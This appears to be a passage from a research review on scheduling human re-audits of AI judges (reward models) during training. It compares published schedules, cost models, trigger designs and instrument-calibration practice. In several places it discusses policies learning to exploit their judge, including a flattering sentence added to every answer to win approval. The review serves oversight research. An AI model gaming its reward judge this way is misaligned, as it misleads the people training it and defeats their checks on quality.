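The team measured how often each human rater matched the majority label, then raised an alarm if the judge's result fell more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. The team applied this rule separately to bad explanations correctly rejected, good ones correctly accepted, and agreement on the reasons for rejection.

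Suppose three raters match the majority on 95%, 90% and 85% of items. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must reach 80%, two standard deviations below the average. If the raters score 95%, 85% and 75% on a harder sample, the threshold falls to 65%. This avoids penalizing the judge for items that people also find difficult, but it makes the rule much more lenient when the raters disagree. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also a rough estimate.

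The judge stayed above the threshold in all five weekly samples, so the alarm never led to a judge refresh. This is weak evidence about the right interval. A judge with a 45% chance of failing the check each week would still pass five weeks in a row about one time in 20.

The raters found problems that did not show up in the agreement figures. Some explanations met every required criterion but still read oddly, and comparisons between stand-up comedy specials sometimes ignored their different cultural settings. When a problem recurred, the team revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Regular labelling can therefore be useful even when the measured error rates look stable, provided someone reads the outputs.

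A weekly interval that suits Netflix may be too long for a policy trained against its judge, because Netflix did not use its judge to train the model that wrote the explanations. The model received the judge's reasons for rejecting an explanation and could revise it up to three times, which created some pressure towards outputs that the judge would accept. But this pressure did not change the model's weights, so it could not build up from week to week as it can in training.

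*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system for the Taobao shopping app, in which a judge helps select the model's own outputs for further training. At each major version update, experts label recent outputs and the team compares their labels with the judge's. If the judge has become substantially worse, the team trains it further on the new labels.

This schedule ties the check to a change in the model instead of the calendar. It guarantees a check before or around each important release, but doesn't protect against a judge that fails in the middle of a long training run. The report doesn't give the time between versions or how often a check has led to retraining.

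It does show how much human labels can improve a judge. Training on them raised the judge's accuracy in identifying users' interests from 68% to 77%. The published precision and recall figures imply that its false-positive rate fell from about 88% to 39%. The original judge had accepted nearly everything, so checking it against human labels before its first use was at least as important as the later schedule.

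Meta's chatbot team worked with longer intervals. Nie and colleagues compared reward models using preference batches dated 25, 31 and 41 days apart. From a model's own batch to the next, accuracy fell by about 15 points after 25 days, 16 after 31 days and 11 after 41 days. The longest gap had the smallest drop, which suggests that elapsed time alone is a poor guide to when a judge needs checking.

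In another Meta experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint and tested them with real users. One was trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model, the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth. The experiment didn't test whether newer human labels help, but it supports drawing the prompts for a re-audit from recent traffic too.

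### Comparing the intervals

None of the studies reviewed here varied only the frequency of human re-audits. Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting human labels throughout training with collecting them only at the start, but they also used the new labels to retrain the judge. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama varied the interval without collecting any new labels. Netflix re-audited its judge every week but did not compare this with another schedule.

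An experiment comparing re-check schedules would need several similar training runs that differ only in the time between checks, with the same judge and the same rule for responding to a bad result. The total number of human labels would also have to be the same, because a more frequent schedule could otherwise do better just by using more of them.

The table lists each team's schedule in the units that team used. No team set its re-checking interval by KL divergence, although several measured it.

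| Source | Interval | Unit | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Throughout training, or only at the start | Stage of training | True reward | Labels collected only at the start gave poor results |
| Ziegler and colleagues | About 50,000 at first, 185,000 later | Training episodes | Human labels | Better summaries than with offline labels, no clear difference on style |
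| Bai and colleagues | About 7 | Days | Human labels | Adopted as a regular schedule, no interval comparison |
| Llama 2 | About 7 | Days | Human labels | Adopted as a regular schedule, no interval comparison |
| Wolf and colleagues | 6,000, for four rounds | Training steps | Gold judge | Large early gains, little improvement after the third round |
| Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama | 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 | Training samples | Gold judge, no new labels | Longest interval did best |
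| Zeng and colleagues, supervised training | 30 to 125 | Training steps | The model's own behaviour | No reliable benefit |
| Zeng and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 6 to 23 | Training steps | The model's own behaviour | Worse than fixed labels on the trained task |
| *Self-Evolve With a Reference* | One, two or never | Rounds of about 24 hours | Mathematics tests | Updating every round did best |
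| Kong and colleagues | 7 | Days | Majority of at least three raters | No alarm in five weeks |
| *RecGPT Technical Report* | Each major update | Model versions | Expert labels | No result reported for the schedule |
| Nie and colleagues | 25, 31 and 41 | Days | Human labels | Accuracy fell sharply by the next batch in every case |

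## How could the interval be set from a labelling budget?

A team can choose a starting interval by weighing the cost of each re-audit against the harm of training with a worsening judge. In a simple model, a judge that worsens four times as fast needs auditing twice as often. If a failure could do lasting damage, the interval can be no longer than the time available to catch it.

No study has tested this model on an AI judge, and the worked examples use invented costs and rates of decline. The published evidence comes from retraining other prediction models and calibrating measuring instruments.

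### Balancing audits against harm

Suppose the judge's error grows steadily after each audit, and every audit brings it back to its starting level. The model uses four quantities.

- T is the interval between audits, in units of training such as 100 steps.
- g is the growth in the judge's error per unit of training.
- h is the cost of training for one unit while the error is one point too high.
- c is the cost of one audit.

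Between audits, the extra error rises from 0 to gT, so it averages gT/2 and costs hgT/2 per unit of training. Spreading the cost of each audit over T units adds c/T. The average cost per unit of training is therefore

hgT/2 + c/T.

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(hg)).

Suppose an audit takes 450 labels and the judge's error grows by one point per 100 steps. Suppose also that the team would give up nine labels to avoid 100 steps of training with one extra point of error. The best interval is √(2 × 450/9) = 10 units of 100 steps, or 1,000 steps. At that interval, the labels used for audits and the harm from judge error together average the equivalent of 90 labels per 100 steps. If the error grows by four points per 100 steps, the best interval falls to 500 steps and that total doubles.

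Rough estimates are good enough for this formula. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the average cost by only 25%, and c, g or h would have to be wrong by a factor of four to cause an error that large. This helps because g is hard to measure. With two audits of 450 labels each, the estimated change in the judge's error has a margin of about plus or minus five percentage points, so the team often can't tell a slow decline from none using one pair of audits. Estimating h is even harder because the team has to put a price on lost quality.

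### Sudden declines and audits that change nothing

Zhou's judge failed within one round, which doesn't fit the assumption of steady growth. The formula still works if sudden failures occur at random and the team can guess how often. Suppose there are f failures per unit of training, and each costs H per unit until an audit catches it. A failure goes undetected for T/2 on average, so the total cost per unit of training becomes fHT/2 + c/T, and the best interval is √(2c/(fH)).

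A 50-point failure that happened once every 5,000 steps on average would give the same 1,000-step interval as the example above. But after each failure, the policy would train on a nearly useless reward for an average of 500 steps.

The assumption that an audit resets the error is less realistic, since measuring the judge doesn't improve it. The team has to refresh the judge, change the reward or return to an earlier checkpoint to stop the harm, so c should include the cost of that work. If refreshing and retesting the judge made each audit cost four times as much, the best interval would double.

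A refresh may also leave some error behind, and labels take time to arrive. In this model, both add a constant to the average cost, so they don't change the best interval. They matter much more when the damage may be permanent.

### When a failure can't be undone

The formula assumes that a team can add up harm and trade it against labels. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, describes when that is reasonable. A setting is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much and what counts is average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may then behave badly for a while after its inputs change, but retraining corrects it before the total damage becomes large.

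In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the total loss over N decisions, relative to a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of ρk√N, so that the average loss per decision shrinks as N grows. This goal is of little use if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is large compared with everything at stake.

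The argument assumes a good training objective. Christiano notes that the mathematical guarantee holds only for problems simpler than neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. He also warns that a low-stakes situation can deteriorate in many small steps that people don't understand. Frequent labelling wouldn't prevent that if the labellers couldn't recognise the mistakes.

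A training run with saved checkpoints is mostly low-stakes because the team can return to an earlier one. This changes when the team releases the policy, deletes its last good checkpoint or runs out of computing time to repeat the lost training. Further training may not repair a damaged policy, as Wolf and colleagues found when new reward models failed to rescue theirs.

A point of no return replaces the formula with a hard limit. If damage becomes permanent R steps after a failure begins, and collecting labels and acting on them takes L steps, then

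T ≤ R − L.

With R = 600 and L = 200, the team has to audit at least every 400 steps, even if the cost formula gives 1,000. If each audit has an 80% chance of detecting the failure, auditing every 200 steps gives the team two chances and cuts the risk of missing it from 20% to about 4%, assuming the misses are independent. If L is larger than R, no interval is short enough, so the team has to pause training until the labels arrive. A planned release should also wait for the results of a final audit.

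### More audits or larger ones?

With a fixed labelling budget, a team doesn't need to assign a value to harm, but it must still choose between frequent audits and precise ones. Suppose it has 4,000 labels for a run of 7,200 steps. Given the earlier sample sizes of 445 labels to detect a five-point shift and 111 to detect a ten-point one, the budget covers either of these plans.

| | Eight large audits | 36 small audits |
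|---|---|---|
| Labels per audit | 445 | 111 |
| Steps between audits | 900 | 200 |
| Shift that one audit detects 80% of the time | 5 points | 10 points |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in the run | 34% | 84% |
| Detectable shift if the team limits that chance to 5% | 6.4 points | 14.4 points |

The last row uses a stricter threshold for each audit to allow for repeated testing. All the figures assume the team knows the judge's starting error exactly.

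The small audits catch sudden, large failures sooner, after an average of 100 steps instead of 450, but are much worse at detecting modest shifts. If the judge's error rises by seven points and stays there, each small audit has only about an 11% chance of detecting it at the stricter threshold, compared with 88% for each large one.

Analysing each small audit separately wastes information, because four of them together contain nearly as many labels as a large one. A team can get some of the benefits of both plans by labelling often and using an e-process to combine the results over time.

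Output length also affects the budget. Casper and colleagues point out that including long conversations makes feedback less efficient to collect. A team that saves money by labelling only short conversations will learn little about how its judge handles long ones.

### Four ways to spend the same budget

We can use the same imagined run to compare four designs. The policy moves one nat of KL divergence per 100 steps for the first 1,200 steps, then one nat per 500 steps. In the sudden decline, the judge's average error jumps by 20 points. In the gradual decline, it grows by one point per 100 steps.

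- **Fixed intervals.** People label 445 outputs every 900 steps.
- **KL intervals.** People label 445 outputs each time the policy has moved another three nats. That means every 300 steps at first and every 1,500 steps later.
- **Constant trickle.** People label about 56 random outputs per 100 steps. An e-process raises an alarm when its imaginary money reaches 20.
- **Trickle with a trigger.** People label half as many random outputs. When the money reaches 5, they label another 445 to confirm the problem.

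| Design | Labels if nothing triggers an extra audit | Average delay, sudden decline | Average delay, gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 3,560 | 450 steps | 1,090 steps |
| KL intervals, decline in the early phase | 3,560 | 150 steps | 790 steps |
| KL intervals, decline in the later phase | 3,560 | 750 steps | 1,390 steps |
| Constant trickle | 4,000 | 150 steps | 1,110 steps |
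| Trickle with a trigger | 2,000 | 160 steps | 1,140 steps |

These are approximate calculations, not simulation results. They assume that a 445-label audit always detects a shift of at least 6.4 points and never a smaller one. A gradual decline therefore takes 640 steps to become detectable and is then detected at the next audit. For the e-processes, the calculations assume that evidence builds half as fast as it would with ideal bets. The delays exclude the time people need to label the outputs.

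The choice between fixed intervals and a trickle makes little difference for a gradual decline, because the shift has to grow before any of these methods can distinguish it from noise. Either trickle detects a sudden decline about three times as fast as fixed audits.

The trigger's main advantage is that it saves labels. If the judge stays reliable, the run uses about half as many labels as it would with the constant trickle, and the reserve is enough for four large audits. The trigger will send a false warning in at most 20% of such runs, and each warning uses 445 labels. A constant trickle also brings the practical problems that Ziegler and colleagues had with continuous labelling.

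KL intervals work best when the judge becomes less accurate while the policy is changing quickly, and worst when the policy learns to exploit the judge late in the run. Adding the flattering sentence from the earlier example to every answer would take only 2.3 nats of KL, too little to trigger an audit by itself. A team using KL intervals should therefore also set a maximum number of steps between audits, although this requires more labels.

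### What tests of triggers have found

Li tested a similar trigger with a strong AI judge in place of people. The strong judge graded 10% of outputs at first, and a larger share as evidence of a fall in quality built up. As in the imagined run, the trigger reduced grading but did not improve detection. It missed a mild fall in one topic in 53% of runs, compared with 50% when the strong judge graded a constant 20% of outputs, and it missed a severe fall in 22% of runs, compared with 12%. When nothing had changed, the strong judge graded only about 11% of outputs, a little over half the constant rate.

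A trigger that requires too much evidence can be worse than a fixed schedule. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, simulated a model that sorted short requests by purpose and passed uncertain ones to people. An audit checked 5% of the answers the model accepted, or about 25 in every 500 items. The trigger started retraining only when the audit labels implied at least a 99% probability that accuracy had fallen below 95%.

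After two kinds of harmful change, the trigger typically first retrained the model 1,924 and 2,792 items later. Retraining on a fixed schedule of every 3,000 items did better in both cases on a combined measure of wrong answers and human checks. When the change was harmless or absent, the trigger did better because it rarely retrained the model. Brom and Weigang left retraining itself out of this measure. When they counted each retraining as 50 human checks, they no longer found a clear difference after the harmful changes.

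The method that handled the harmful changes best used the latest labels every 500 items to reset how confident the model had to be before its answer was accepted. It never retrained the model. It had the lowest cost of the nine methods tested, but it used roughly three to four times as many labels as the trigger. Slow triggers may therefore fail partly because they have too few labels.

### How retraining costs change the schedule

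Research on when to retrain ordinary prediction models supports the basic trade-off in the formula. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds the cost of retraining to the cost of prediction errors and looks for the schedule with the lowest total. On Australian electricity price data, the best schedule in hindsight retrained the model 5.6 times on average at a low retraining cost, and never at nine times that cost. A standard drift detector, which doesn't take costs into account, retrained the model about once in both cases.

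Regol and colleagues also prove that, over N periods, the best schedule retrains at most

N − √(α/L)

times. Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L is the largest change in a model's error rate from training it on one period's data instead of the next. If α is 1 and L is 0.01, retraining never pays within ten periods. The bound is too loose to set an interval for a long run, but it can show that a short one needs no retraining. Their own scheduling method still worked well when they gave it a wrong value for α, which fits the formula's tolerance of rough estimates.

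Regular intervals often do worse than rules that respond to measured harm. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compared the best regular interval with a rule that retrains when the estimated loss from keeping the old model passes a threshold. On seven of nine datasets, the threshold rule came closer than the regular interval to the schedule that was best in hindsight. On one simulated dataset, the best regular interval jumped from two batches to ten as retraining became more expensive. Its data changed abruptly every ten batches, so the best schedule followed the timing of those changes rather than a smooth square-root rule.

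Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, tested a trigger based on KL divergence in a simulated forecasting task. The divergence measured how far the model in use had fallen behind a copy that kept learning, not how far a policy had moved during training. In Katz's main comparison, the trigger had a lower total cost than a tuned fixed schedule in all 72 scenarios with a change, by about 32% on average. Its total cost was also lower than that of a tuned detector that added up the old model's losses in accuracy in 58 scenarios, but by only 2.5% on average.

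Katz had to correct the KL divergence for the time since the last retraining, because the divergence rose even when the data stayed the same. A team would likewise need to learn how much KL divergence is normal in a successful run before using it as a trigger.

In all these studies, the data changed for reasons unrelated to the model's weaknesses, so one schedule's advantage over another may not hold when a policy is trained against its judge.

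### How laboratories set calibration intervals

Laboratories face a similar problem with thermometers, gauges and other instruments that become less accurate between calibrations. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), by the international measurement bodies ILAC and OIML, recommends balancing risk against cost. It finds no single best method, but advises against fixed intervals that nobody reviews. Three of its methods would suit AI judges.

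The staircase method adjusts the interval after each calibration. For example, a laboratory lengthens it if the instrument's error is at most 80% of the permitted maximum, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. With a permitted shift of five points, a team would audit its judge less often after measuring a shift of four points or less. But if the true shift were five points, an audit of 445 labels would still measure four points or less about 29% of the time. Requiring two such results in a row before lengthening the interval would reduce this risk to about 8%.

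Another method is to set the interval by hours of use instead of calendar time, which suits instruments that wear out through use. For a judge, the equivalent is to set it by training steps or KL divergence instead of weeks.

In the third method, a simple device checks the instrument's most important readings at least daily, and the instrument goes for full calibration if it fails a check. ILAC and OIML warn that the instrument may fail in a way the device doesn't measure, and that the device itself may change. A cheap automatic check on an AI judge has the same two weaknesses.

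Laboratories don't rely on triggers alone. NIST (2019), the US measurement institute, doesn't accept "as needed" as a calibration interval without further conditions. INAB's *Policy on measurement traceability* (2024), from Ireland's accreditation body, requires recalibration before accuracy is likely to change enough to matter and, where necessary, shorter intervals after poor results. A team that uses a trigger should also set a maximum interval.

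The maximum interval matters more for a judge than for a thermometer, because a policy in training can start exploiting a new weakness in the judge just after a series of good audits. Good audits are therefore a weaker reason to wait longer before the next one.
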